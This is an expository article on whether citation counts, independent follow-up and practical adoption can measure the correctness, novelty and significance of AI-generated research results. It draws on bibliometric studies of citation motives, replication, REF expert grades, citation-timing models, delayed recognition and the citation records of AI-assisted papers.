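# Citations, follow-up work and expert adoption as measures of the value of AI research results

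## What uptake is and which questions about a result it can answer

Uptake is the use of a research result by people other than its producers. They may cite the paper, extend or test its findings, or apply them in a laboratory, a clinic or software. Universities and funders have long counted these uses, especially citations, when judging human research. Uptake is now a proposed test for research by AI systems too, because those systems produce proofs, hypotheses, designs and whole papers faster than specialists can judge them.

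If a system produces a thousand results in a month, someone has to decide which of them matter. Real cases have come close to this. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of related results. It had put about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and selected from the output. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics, cites OpenAI's figure that most of the results took the model about three hours of computing each. A referee can easily spend longer than that on a single proof. Checking also takes up some of the time that AI saves. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on the economics of peer review, cites a survey in which 46% of scientists who save time with AI reported spending more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its output.

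### Correct, new, significant

Asking which results matter combines three questions: whether a result is correct, whether it is new, and whether it is significant. A result is new if nobody had known or published it before, and significant if it makes a difference to its field or to practice.

Suppose an AI system reports a cheap coating that stops steel from rusting in seawater. The coating might work and meet a need in shipyards, but if a patent from 1987 gives the same recipe, the result is correct and significant but not new. Or the recipe might be new and something shipyards would want, but the test rig had a faulty sensor and the steel does rust. Or the recipe might be new and work, but only on an alloy that nobody builds with. Strictly speaking, significance applies only to results already known to be correct and new. In practice, people have to guess at it beforehand, because they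 use that guess to choose which results to check properly.

Assessors of human research make nearly the same distinctions. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that groups of academics trying to define research quality tend to avoid citations and settle on rigour, originality and significance. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), which grades research at British universities, based its star grades on the same three criteria in REF 2014's *Assessment criteria and level definitions*. Rigour is the closest thing to correctness that a reader can judge by reading a paper, though a careful study can still reach a false conclusion.

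Whether a result is correct and whether it is new are separate questions, most visibly in mathematics, where a computer can settle the first. A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, establishes that a statement, as someone has encoded it, follows from the axioms. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that models can produce statements that pass this check but are not new. Defining "new" as "absent from Lean's main library" does not solve the problem, because it would include trivial statements that any automated prover could prove and theorems that mathematicians published long ago but nobody formalised. *From Solvers to Research* describes a project in which an AI system and human experts went through 700 of Paul Erdős's conjectures that a database listed as open. Of the 13 they classed as dealt with, five seemed to have new solutions by the system,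 and the other eight already had solutions in the literature.

No program checks whether a result is significant. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) raises the possibility of a separate "AI mathematics" made up of discoveries that humans already know or find uninteresting.

### What the signals are evidence of

Uptake comes in three forms. A citation is a reference in a later paper. Independent follow-up is work that extends, tests or depends on the result, by people with no stake in the system that produced it. Adoption is practical use, in a laboratory, a clinic, a software library or an industrial process. A citation takes only a line of text, but a follow-up study can take months, all wasted if the result is wrong, and a hospital that adopts a result puts patients at risk. Follow-up and adoption should therefore be better evidence than citations, but they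 are also much rarer.

Nobody can observe research quality directly, which *Citation models and research evaluation* (2022) calls the fundamental problem of the field, so any count is at best an indicator of something else. Citations mostly indicate significance, and only within science. In *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*, Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019) argue that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, and find no evidence that they reflect soundness, originality or value to society.

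That conclusion might not hold if papers tend to be strong or weak in every respect at once, because a measure of one virtue would then serve for the rest. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) treats this as a real possibility that is likely to vary between fields. *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* (2022) is more sceptical, and describes citation counts as imperfect in most fields and useless in some of the arts and humanities. Even where the virtues occur together in human papers, there is reason to doubt that they will in AI-generated ones. A coherent manuscript used to be weak evidence that somebody had done the work, but a language model can write one around an argument that breaks down halfway.

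Independent follow-up also bears on correctness, because anyone who builds on a theorem or repeats an experiment has a motive to look for flaws. Adoption does too, within limits. If the ship does not rust, the coating works, even if the theory behind it is wrong. Uptake helps least with novelty. The shipyard can use the coating whether or not the 1987 patent already described it, and later authors can cite a rediscovery for years without noticing that it is one. Judging novelty takes someone who knows the literature. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), an account of AI-guided proofs in a branch of analysis, names the need for such expertise as a practical constraint on the whole enterprise.

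### From publication to citation

After publication, somebody has to come across the result, read it closely enough to see what it offers, use it, and say so in print. The process can stop at any of these steps.

*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) warns that large volumes of superficially adequate work can make important results hard to find and scatter claims across papers that barely differ. Readers then have to choose what to read, but *The Verification Bottleneck* suggests that they are losing their means of doing so, because the surface features that journals use for a first screening may no longer reveal much about the underlying science.

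A careful reader may still decide not to act on a result. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that senior scientists in every field were less willing to pursue AI-generated hypotheses, most markedly in the social sciences. They may be choosier about all hypotheses, so the finding does not establish a prejudice against AI, but their reluctance reduces uptake in either case.

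The last step is unreliable because results can be used without being cited and cited without being used. An engineer who adopts a design seldom writes a paper about it. Lepori, Andersen and Donnay (2025), in *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics*, suggest that language models may insert references because the words match an existing text, whereas a human author would have got the idea from that source. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) found that every model it tested concentrated its citations on certain papers and left others out far more than it would have by choosing without preference, while human experts given the same task did not.

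A low citation count is much harder to interpret than a high one. The result may be worthless, nobody may have seen it, or the people who use it may not write papers. It may also be too early to tell, since citations take time to arrive.

### The two rivals

A benchmark score measures a system's performance on a fixed set of tasks with a set way of marking. It is available within hours or days, costs little to repeat, and allows a direct comparison between systems. But somebody has to know beforehand what a right answer looks like. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that carry research from idea to paper, concludes that evaluators have become much better at certifying decidable cases but have made little progress on the most valuable case, which is undecidable. Some benchmarks try to get closer to that case by having a system rediscover a published finding, but a rediscovery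 is by definition not new. The score also describes the system rather than any particular result, so a system with an excellent score can still produce a false theorem.

An expert panel is a group of specialists who judge a result directly, as referees do for a journal and raters do in a study. The next round of the British exercise will be one of the largest examples. REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025) describes expert review with 34 disciplinary sub-panels. Universities will submit work from 2021 to 2028, the panels will assess it during 2029, and the results will be published that December. A panel can address all three questions, even before anyone has cited the work. However, this takes specialists' time, which is in short supply, and the panel's verdict on significance is partly a forecast. Panel judgments are also not always separate from citation counts, since REF 2029's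 guidance on research outputs (2025) left the panels to develop the approach to citation data.

### Comparing papers of different ages

Raw citation counts favour old papers and crowded fields. A normalised citation count adjusts for both. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaReward*, needed one for a benchmark of research ideas, and theirs is about as simple as such a measure can be:

$$C_{\text{norm}}(p) = \frac{C(p)}{D(p)} \times D_{\max}$$

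Here $C(p)$ is the number of citations paper $p$ has so far, $D(p)$ is the number of days since its release, and $D_{\max}$ is the age in days of the oldest paper in the comparison group. Suppose paper A, the oldest in the group, has 60 citations in 300 days, and paper B has 40 in 150 days. A scores 60/300 × 300 = 60 and B scores 40/150 × 300 = 80, so B ranks higher although it has fewer citations. Multiplying by $D_{\max}$ doesn't affect the ranking, because $D_{\max}$ is the same for every paper in the group. It only turns a daily rate into a number that looks like a citation count.

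The formula corrects only for age, so Xin and colleagues correct for field by choosing which papers to compare. They compare papers only if they belong to the same category of the preprint server arXiv, came out within the same three months, do not cite each other, and score above 0.95 on an automatic measure of textual similarity.

Half of B's 80 citations are projected, and the projection is right only if papers gather citations at a constant rate. If B's rate halves after day 150, it will have 60 citations at day 300 and the two papers will tie. If papers instead start slowly and speed up, the formula underestimates the younger paper's count. Xin and colleagues limit these errors in several ways. Their three-month window would keep A and B out of the same group. A pair also enters the benchmark only if one paper scores at least twice as high as the other and has at least 30 actual citations,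 so B's lead of four to three would be too small. These rules do not remove the hype effect, which is the extra attention a paper gets from a fashionable topic, a famous producer or publicity.

### Whose results the data describe

An AI-generated result is a finding, proof, design or paper whose main content an AI system produced. In AI-assisted research, people lead the work and use AI for analysis, prediction or writing. An AI tool differs from both. AlphaFold, for example, is a program that people built and others use to predict protein structures, and a citation to it credits the tool.

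Most of the data on uptake concern tools and AI-assisted research. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), for instance, finds that papers that adopt AI are more likely to be highly cited after both three and ten years. A paper with ten years of citations in 2026 was published in 2016 or earlier, before today's language models existed, so the ten-year finding cannot be about machines that write proofs.

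AI-generated results often have no uptake to count yet. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) therefore scored each AI-generated idea by the citations of the human papers closest to it in content, and the ideas scored 21.3% lower than human follow-on papers. This score is a weak substitute for actual citations, because when the same method was used to predict the citations of human papers, the rank correlation was 0.155, where 1 would be a perfect match of order and 0 no relation.

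The boundary between generated and assisted is also blurry. *AutoResearch AI*, a May 2026 survey of research automation, sets out a scale from L0, where humans do everything, to L4, where AI does research from end to end and needs no human for routine work. At L1 the AI helps with bounded tasks, at L2 it carries out substantial parts of the work and humans verify them, and at L3 it leads while humans assist. Even a pipeline that goes from idea to finished manuscript stays at L2 as long as people decide whether the output is valid and new. The survey found no field with convincing evidence of L3, but it was published before OpenAI released a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September. About 10,000 OpenAI agents had worked on the proof for 88 hours, and the release included a version that a computer can check. Three days later the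 Clay Mathematics Institute, which oversees the prize for the problem, called it "apparently" settled but had not yet done its own evaluation. However, the scale measures who is in control, and a result can be AI-generated at L2 if the system supplied the main content and people checked it.

### Five dimensions and a warning

*AutoResearch AI* also has the fullest scheme for judging what such systems produce, with five dimensions. Novelty, validity and impact correspond roughly to new, correct and significant, although validity covers the whole chain from question and method to conclusion. Reliability is whether the system behaves consistently when someone runs it again or changes the conditions slightly. Provenance is whether a later reader can trace a claim back to the data, tools and human interventions behind it. Reliability and provenance concern the process more than the result, and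 they matter most to someone deciding whether to trust the next result from the same source.

The survey distinguishes these targets of judgement from the instruments that supply evidence about them, such as benchmarks, expert review, reruns and follow-up over time. It identifies the central error in current practice as "authority borrowing", which means presenting a system's strength on one dimension as though it implied strength on the others. For example, a system completes a benchmark or gets a paper into a workshop, and its makers claim scientific impact. The same error can occur with uptake when people assume that a heavily cited result is true, although citations are not evidence of truth.

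Impact is the dimension that standard benchmarks capture least well. Only one of the 23 evaluation instruments in the survey's table has impact marked as a primary target. A result has impact if it redirects later inquiry, improves methods or makes further discoveries possible. Benchmarks miss this mostly because these effects appear slowly, and evaluators prefer what they can measure as soon as a run ends. Evaluators usually rely on human experts or a language model to judge impact instead. The survey regards both as stopgaps because judges disagree, respond to presentation, and have no ground truth to calibrate against. It therefore argues for following AI-generated papers over the long term and recording who adopts them, reuses their code or data, and builds on them.

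Such a study would be informative only if it fixed its list of results at the start and kept the ignored ones on it. OpenAI's 372 families would be a reasonable list, but they couldn't be used to calculate a success rate, because OpenAI chose what to publish from its work on about 4,000 problems. The study would also need to record corrections. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts after a shared sign error invalidated a construction they relied on, and any citations they had already received would still be counted.

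## What citation counts show in human science, and how long they take

AI-generated results have hardly begun to collect citations, so most of what is known about interpreting citation counts comes from decades of research on papers that people wrote. The problems researchers found also apply to using citations to judge AI results, because the counts depend on the same habits of reading and citing.

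### Why authors cite

The textbook reason for citing a paper is that the author used its method or started from its result. Authors also cite to give readers background, to criticise, and out of courtesy or self-interest. *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015) reports on a survey of about 200 researchers, who gave high quality and a similar topic among their main reasons for citing a paper. But 46% also said they would cite a paper because its author was well known, 32% to please a journal's editors by citing papers from that journal, 26% to stay on good terms with people in their field, and 23% to point out the paper's gaps. A citation count includes citations made for all of these reasons, as well as any that somebody bought.

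Only the citing author really knows whether a reference mattered. *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) reports an email survey that asked researchers about two references in a paper they had published in 2015. The survey received answers from 9,380 researchers about 17,154 references. They rated each reference from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without it) to 5 (it motivated the whole project). About 54% of the references scored 1 or 2, and a 2 meant something like an extra sentence or two in the discussion section.

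The share may be somewhat lower than 54% for the literature as a whole, because the team sampled cited papers evenly from every level of the citation ranking. In practice, the top tenth of papers receives as much as half of all citations, and references to highly cited papers tended to be more influential. A reference to a paper with a single citation had a 6.2% chance of having had a major influence, meaning a score of 4 or 5. The chance was 15.6% for a paper with 1,000 citations and 20.6% for one with 10,000. Raw counts therefore understate the difference in influence between highly cited and rarely cited papers, although about four in five citations had less than a major influence even for a paper with 10,000. Only about 15% of the people invited finished the survey, and they may not be typical.

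Part of a famous paper's advantage comes from the citation count itself. Teplitskiy and colleagues displayed the reference's citation count on a random 15% of the forms before asking the author to rate its quality. For papers in the less-cited half, authors who saw the count gave lower ratings for overall quality, significance, generalisability and novelty than authors who didn't. Their validity ratings were also lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Seeing the count made no substantial difference for papers in the more-cited half. These authors had already cited the papers, so the effect could well be larger on someone seeing a paper for the first time.

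Citations can attract more citations. As *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) explains, researchers can't read everything relevant, so they use citation counts as a shortcut for judging quality. They then read and cite what others have already cited. Two results of equal merit can end up with very different citation counts because one was cited a few times early on. The shortcut is likely to matter even more when a laboratory releases several hundred results in a day.

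### Citations and findings that fail to replicate

Citation counts might still favour true findings, even though some citations acknowledge a real intellectual debt and others are a courtesy. Replication studies, which repeat an earlier study with new evidence, can test this. In the social sciences, the original finding often fails to replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of 164 papers, of which 49% gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. If researchers could tell which findings were sound when choosing what to cite, sound papers should have more citations.

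In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) counted citations through the end of 2019 for 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate. The papers came from psychology journals, economics journals, and *Nature* and *Science*. Those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close after the failures became public, and only 12% of later papers' citations to the failed findings acknowledged the failure.

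Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, though they acknowledge that the data can't establish this. Before the replications, experts bet on which findings would hold up and did well, so reviewers could presumably have spotted many of the weak papers too. Newer evidence suggests that replicability is harder to predict than those bets made it seem. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* reports a median correlation of only 0.23 between replicability and human or machine predictions of it.

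Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed the data and did not find the citation gap between papers that replicated and papers that did not. One of Raff's objections is that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, although in these data the mean is 438 and the variance 504,639. Raff instead fitted a model that follows citations year by year and gives each field its own baseline, and found no relation between replication and citations in any of the three original groups. In medicine, papers whose results held up had more citations, and the same was true in a separate set of machine learning papers.

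The two analyses also used different sets of papers. Raff found 139 papers in the shared data and could not work out how the original analysis had arrived at 80. The original paper's methods section suggests that the difference comes from the psychology project, which covered 100 papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy kept only the 41 on which experts had placed bets. Adding 18 papers from economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science* gives 80, and using all 100 psychology papers gives 139. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report much the same result with nearly all the psychology papers included, but concede that the psychology project on its own shows only a small gap that isn't significant.

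The original analysis used robust standard errors, which allow for a variance larger than the mean, so the Poisson objection is weaker than it sounds. The small sample is a bigger worry. The estimated gap was widest for *Nature* and *Science*, which contributed 21 papers, and citation counts are so uneven that a few famous papers can change the average a lot, so the figure of 153 is fragile. But none of these analyses found a clear tendency for sound findings in the social sciences to attract more citations, and *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also reports that citations do not predict replicability in psychology. A high citation count therefore can't serve as a check on correctness in those fields.

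Researchers cite a paper less after it fails to replicate, but the change is slow. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared the citations of 228 papers before and after a failed replication appeared. They estimated that an average paper received 20.8 citations a year afterwards instead of 24.1, a fall of 14%, and that the fall grew with time. Comparing each paper with its own past avoids the problem that famous and obscure papers differ in many ways, but other criticism published in the same years could have caused some of the decline.

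Retraction, where a journal withdraws a paper, has a stronger effect. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, examined more than 3,000 retracted papers and found that they went from about five citations a year to two, while similar papers that were not retracted rose from four to five. Two citations a year is still a lot for a retracted paper.

### Agreement with expert judgement

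Britain's REF allows a much larger comparison, because its experts grade every submitted paper from one star to four. *The Metric Tide*, a 2015 report on whether metrics could replace those experts, compared the REF 2014 grades with citations, paper by paper. The correlations it found were roughly 0.2 to 0.4, according to *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF* (Traag and Waltman, 2018). *The Metric Tide* concluded that metrics should support expert judgement and not replace it.

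The correlation varies widely between fields. The report's statistical supplement put it at about 0.7 in clinical medicine and 0.6 in chemistry, physics and biology, but below 0.3 in most of the social sciences, arts and humanities. Mike Thelwall and colleagues repeated the comparison with 87,739 articles from REF 2021 in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* They took the logarithm of each paper's citation count, to limit the effect of a few very high counts, and divided it by the average for the paper's field and year. The correlations with the experts' grades ranged from 0.02 to 0.57 across the 34 subject areas. Chemistry had the highest correlation, and mathematics had 0.35.

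Thelwall and colleagues also looked for a citation count high enough to guarantee quality, but found none. They checked the 25 most cited papers in each subject, and in every subject at least one had fewer than four stars, the top grade. They conclude that in most subjects even an extremely highly cited paper is likely to fall short of that grade.

In 11 subjects, assessors who disagreed could consult citation data, so the grades are not fully independent of the counts, which would raise the correlations. But universities submit what they think is their best work, and most of it gets three or four stars. This narrow range of grades tends to lower the correlations.

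Agreement is often much better for whole departments. Traag and Waltman argue that it should be tested at this level because the REF exists to assess institutions. For each department, they compared the share of papers rated four stars with the share among the most cited 10% in their field and year. The correlation was above 0.8 in clinical medicine, physics, chemistry, economics and public health. In physics it was 0.86, about as high as they would expect between two panels grading the same papers. They used a simulation to estimate how well two panels would agree, because nobody has run the REF twice. Replacing the experts with citations would typically have changed a physics department's share of four-star papers by about three percentage points, compared with an average share of about 30% across all subjects.

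The usual explanation is that errors roughly cancel over a hundred papers, since some papers get a few courtesy citations and others go unnoticed. This raises the correlation only if departments really differ in quality. If each department were a random set of papers, averaging would shrink the differences in quality as fast as it shrank the errors. Errors also don't cancel when they run in the same direction, for instance if everything from a famous department gets extra attention.

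In mathematics, averaging over a department's papers does little to strengthen the correlation between citations and REF scores. The correlation was 0.39 for departments in REF 2014 and 0.35 for single papers in REF 2021, though the two studies measured citations differently. This suggests that citation counts would be a weak guide to the value of the 372 families of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, whether they are judged one at a time or as a batch.

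Total citation counts agree with reviewers' ratings far more closely than averages do, but mostly because of department size. Traag and Waltman found that in mathematics, the number of four-star papers in a department and the number of highly cited papers had a correlation of 0.96. Large departments have more of both. A laboratory that publishes thousands of AI-generated results will also collect many citations because of its volume, so citations per result are the fairer measure.

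### A model of the delay

Thelwall and colleagues left out articles published after 2018 so that each paper had at least two years to collect citations. *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?* (2022), which also uses REF 2021 grades, leaves out the same years because newer articles' citation counts had not had time to stabilize.

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, modelled how a paper's count grows. They combined three ingredients. Papers with many citations attract more of them, ideas lose their novelty with age, and papers differ in what the authors call fitness, meaning how strongly the research community responds to them. Together these give the number of citations a paper has collected by time $t$ after publication:

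$$c(t) = m\left[\exp\left(\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right)-1\right]$$

- $m$ is the average number of references in a new paper. The authors set it to 30 and report that their results don't depend on the choice.
- $\lambda$ is the paper's fitness relative to other papers.
- $\mu$ sets how soon the citations come. A larger $\mu$ means a longer wait.
- $\sigma$ sets how slowly the citations die away.
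- $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1.

As time passes, $\Phi$ approaches 1, so the paper's final total is $m(e^{\lambda}-1)$. This total doesn't depend on $\mu$ or $\sigma$, so papers with the same fitness end up with the same number of citations, whether they gather them quickly or slowly.

Three invented papers illustrate the formula, all with $m = 30$, $\sigma = 1$ and time in days. Paper A has $\lambda = 2$ and $\mu = 7$. Paper B is equally fit but slower, with $\lambda = 2$ and $\mu = 8.5$. Paper C is as quick as A but less fit, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 7$. Two years is 730 days, and $\ln 730$ is about 6.59, so $\Phi(6.59 - 7) = \Phi(-0.41)$, or about 0.34. A's citation count after two years is therefore $30(e^{0.68}-1)$, or about 29.

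| Time since publication | A: important, fast | B: important, slow | C: minor, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 years | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| 10 years | 146 | 35 | 17 |
| 20 years | 179 | 81 | 19 |
| Final total | 192 | 192 | 19 |

A committee that ranked these papers by citations after two years would put B last, behind a paper that will end up with a tenth as many. After five years, B would still be last, but only narrowly. A reaches half of its final total in a little over five years, while B takes about 24.

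Early citations can also make a whole journal appear to decline while its papers are becoming more influential. Wang and colleagues used a model to estimate that the final total for a typical paper in the biology journal *Cell* rose from 366 citations for papers published in 1996 to 573 about a decade later. Over the same period, the typical time for those citations to arrive grew from 2.4 years to 4. The journal's impact factor, which reflects only early citations, fell from 38.7 in 1998 to around 30.

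Wang and colleagues fitted the model to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s, then predicted a range for each paper's count 25 years later. The true count fell inside the range for 93.5% of the papers. This may overstate the model's accuracy, since a wide enough range would contain almost any count. *Citation models and research evaluation* recounts a dispute in which three critics, Wang, Mei and Hicks, argued that a much simpler prediction did equally well. The team that built the model replied that they were trying to capture how citations actually accumulate. The example above relies only on the theory's more modest claim that equally important papers can gather citations at very different speeds.

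The model also can't show that B is important at the two-year mark, because $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would have to be estimated from only two citations. At that point, an important paper that gathers citations slowly looks the same as one that will never matter.

### Sleeping beauties

In the model, a paper's citations rise once and then fade. The model's authors acknowledge exceptions, such as Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random networks, whose citations rose sharply four decades after publication, when network science became a field. Bibliometricians call such papers sleeping beauties.

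Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched for them among 22 million papers. Earlier studies had picked a minimum length of sleep and a minimum number of later citations, so the number of sleeping beauties they found depended on where they drew the lines. Ke and colleagues replaced the thresholds with a score. Plot a paper's citations per year and draw a straight line from the year of publication to the peak year. The score $B$ adds up how far the paper fell below that line each year:

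$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t-c_t}{\max\{1,\,c_t\}}$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of citations in year $t$, $\ell_t$ is the height of the line that year, and $t_m$ is the peak year. Suppose a paper gets no citations until year 10, when it peaks at 20. The line climbs by 2 a year, so the score is 0 + 2 + 4 + ... + 18 = 90. If the paper had received two citations a year from year 1 to year 9, the score would be 36, because dividing by $c_t$ reduces the score further when a paper has early citations. A paper whose citations grew by the same number each year up to the peak scores 0.

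Some papers, known as sleeping beauties, get few citations for years before they attract attention. One physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722 on the beauty coefficient, which measures this delayed recognition. It had few citations a year until 1994 and peaked in 2000. A statistics paper that Karl Pearson published in 1901 drew little attention for more than a century. The famous 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on a paradox in quantum mechanics is also among the top sleeping beauties in physics.

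Ke and colleagues call sleeping beauties far from exceptional, because the scores form a continuous range with no gap between them and ordinary papers. Yet the great majority of papers have low scores, and citations to nearly 90% have already peaked and dropped sharply. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) restates an earlier finding that the chance of waking from a deep sleep falls steeply as the sleep gets longer. So an evaluator who writes off a paper after ten years with almost no citations will usually be right, but the exceptions include some very important work.

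Ke and colleagues found that physics, chemistry and mathematics produce top sleeping beauties at higher rates than other fields, and that the late recognition tends to come from a different discipline. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) reports that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry, and engineering and computer science were oriented towards applications. It also examines whether patents cite such papers before other scientists do, as earlier work on the natural sciences had suggested. If they do, a record of adoption could pick up some results that citations miss for years.

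### How long to wait

A citation window is the period during which an evaluator counts citations. The evidence on how long it should be seems at first to conflict. Thelwall and colleagues found that lengthening the minimum window from two years to five barely changed how well citations agreed with expert grades. Raff cites earlier research in which citations in the first two years strongly predicted a paper's long-term total. But Wang and colleagues found that papers with equal counts at year two had increasingly different counts in later years, and that the link between early and late citations broke down for the papers that were eventually cited most. Ke and colleagues found many papers that became influential more than 50 years after publication.

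These findings mostly concern different tasks. A window of two to five years seems adequate for comparing large groups of ordinary papers, where a few slow starters make little difference, but it is a poor way to find the single most important result. The comparison with expert grades can't reveal that weakness, because the experts graded the papers at about the time the citations were counted. If the experts and the citing authors both overlooked a paper, that counts as agreement.

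The evidence is too thin to recommend a citation window for each field. The model gives a typical arrival time of about three years for the *New England Journal of Medicine* and four for *Cell*, so a two-year window may be short even in medicine and biology. The higher rates of late recognition in physics, chemistry and mathematics are a reason to use a longer one there. Counts over a short window also partly reflect how quickly a journal's papers collect citations, which can be mistaken for merit. Wang and colleagues followed papers of equal fitness in three journals. In the first few years, those in *Cell* were ahead and those in *Physical Review B* behind, but by year 20 their counts had largely converged.

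A cautious evaluator would therefore count citations at several points, such as after two, five and ten years. For the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, the two-year count will be ready in October 2028 and the five-year count in 2031. By then the model that wrote them will probably be long out of use, which is one reason some researchers try to forecast citations instead of waiting for them.

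## Citation records of research done with AI, and the effect of hype

Scientists have used AI for decades, so AI-assisted research has a long citation record. Papers that use AI get more citations on average than other papers, and researchers disagree about why. AI may make research more useful, stronger scientists may adopt it sooner, or the AI label may attract readers regardless of what the paper contains.

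### The study of 41 million papers

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

There were too many papers to read, so Hao and colleagues trained a language model called BERT to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts. They first trained it with papers from eight well-known AI journals and conferences as positive examples and a random 1% of the other papers as negative ones. They then used the model to find more venues that mostly publish AI papers, and trained it again on those. To check the model, 12 experts labelled 1,320 papers, with three experts reading each one. Against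 these labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of papers using AI that the model flagged.

The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. "AI" is used broadly here, and one of the most common methods is principal component analysis, the statistical technique from Karl Pearson's 1901 sleeping beauty paper. Only 4.8 million of the 41.3 million papers date from 2023 or later, when language models came into wide use. The results for those years are in the same direction but are based on much less data.

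Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. This suggests that they got roughly 60% more citations per paper (4.84 / 3.02 ≈ 1.6).

That ratio is only approximate. The citations a scientist receives in one year can go to papers from many earlier years, so a group with longer careers can have a higher ratio even if its papers are no better cited. A few extremely well-cited people can also pull up the citation average, so a ratio of two group averages differs from the average ratio for individuals. AI users also publish papers that don't use AI. When Hao and colleagues compared papers instead of people, AI papers received 98.7% more citations a year, a ratio of about 2. Among scientists who had published for at least ten years in a row, AI users had 2.41 times the papers and 4.31 times the citations, a ratio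 of about 1.8.

The figure of 3.02 is probably biased too. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues counted any scientist who had published an AI paper as an AI user. A scientist with 100 papers has far more chances to qualify than one with three, so AI users would look more productive even if AI didn't raise productivity.

### Topics and follow-on engagement

Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. They used a model that represents each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects are close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from each field and measured the distance from the group's central point to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times, and did the same for papers without AI. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers. This compares two groups of papers, so it doesn't establish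 that science as a whole has become 4.63% narrower. The most likely reason for the difference is data, since AI use was more common in topics whose papers often mention datasets.

Their other finding about science as a whole concerns what they call follow-on engagement, which is how often the papers that cite the same work also cite each other:

$$EG = \frac{k}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{2k}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of papers that cite the original, and $k$ is the number of citations among those $n$ papers. The denominator is the number of pairs of citing papers. Each pair can contribute at most one citation, because only the later paper can cite the earlier one. Suppose five papers cite a new method for predicting crystal structures. They form 10 pairs, so if there are three citations among them, engagement is 30%. If none of the five papers cites another, engagement is 0, although the original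 has five citations.

Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers in relative terms, equivalent to a fall from 30% to about 23%. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI papers attract many researchers to established problems without the dense exchange typical of an emerging field.

A more innocent explanation for the low engagement is that people who use the same general tool often have no reason to cite each other. A malaria researcher and a plant biologist can both cite AlphaFold without having anything else in common. The study's own data fit this explanation, since the papers that cited an AI paper were spread 3.46% more widely across topics than those that cited other papers. The score also tends to fall as citations accumulate. Ten citing papers form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, so to keep the score constant, each paper in the larger group would have to exchange citations with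 11 times as many of the others. AI papers have about twice as many citations as other papers, so the comparison is fair only between papers with similar citation counts. Low engagement is therefore weak evidence against a tool. It would be more worrying for a theory, because people who work on the same theory should be debating it with each other.

AI papers also had lower disruption scores. A paper scores highly on this measure if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on, as they might if it had replaced that work. So AI papers seem mostly to have developed existing lines of research.

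### Two studies with more controls

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, by Ding, Lawson and Shapira, compares 697,551 papers that used AI with 430,165 that didn't. The AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for recombining knowledge, meaning their reference lists combined journals that are rarely cited together. They were also 5.0 points more likely to introduce a new term that a later paper reused. They were 8.9 points more likely to be in the top tenth of their field by citations after three years, and 9.6 points more likely on the ten-year measure. The ten-year measure doesn't always cover ten years, because it includes papers published as late as 2024 with whatever citations they had so far.

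The novelty results are weaker than they look. The authors concede that the recombination result may be largely mechanical, since anyone who applies computer vision to cell biology has to cite both literatures. AI papers were more likely to introduce a new term only after the authors adjusted for differences such as field, year, team size and the number of phrases in the title and abstract. Before any adjustment, 20.6% of AI papers introduced a new term, compared with 22.4% of the others.

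The same kind of adjustment made the citation gap larger. After three years, the unadjusted gap was about four points, less than half the adjusted one. Presumably AI papers tend to have other features that are associated with fewer citations.

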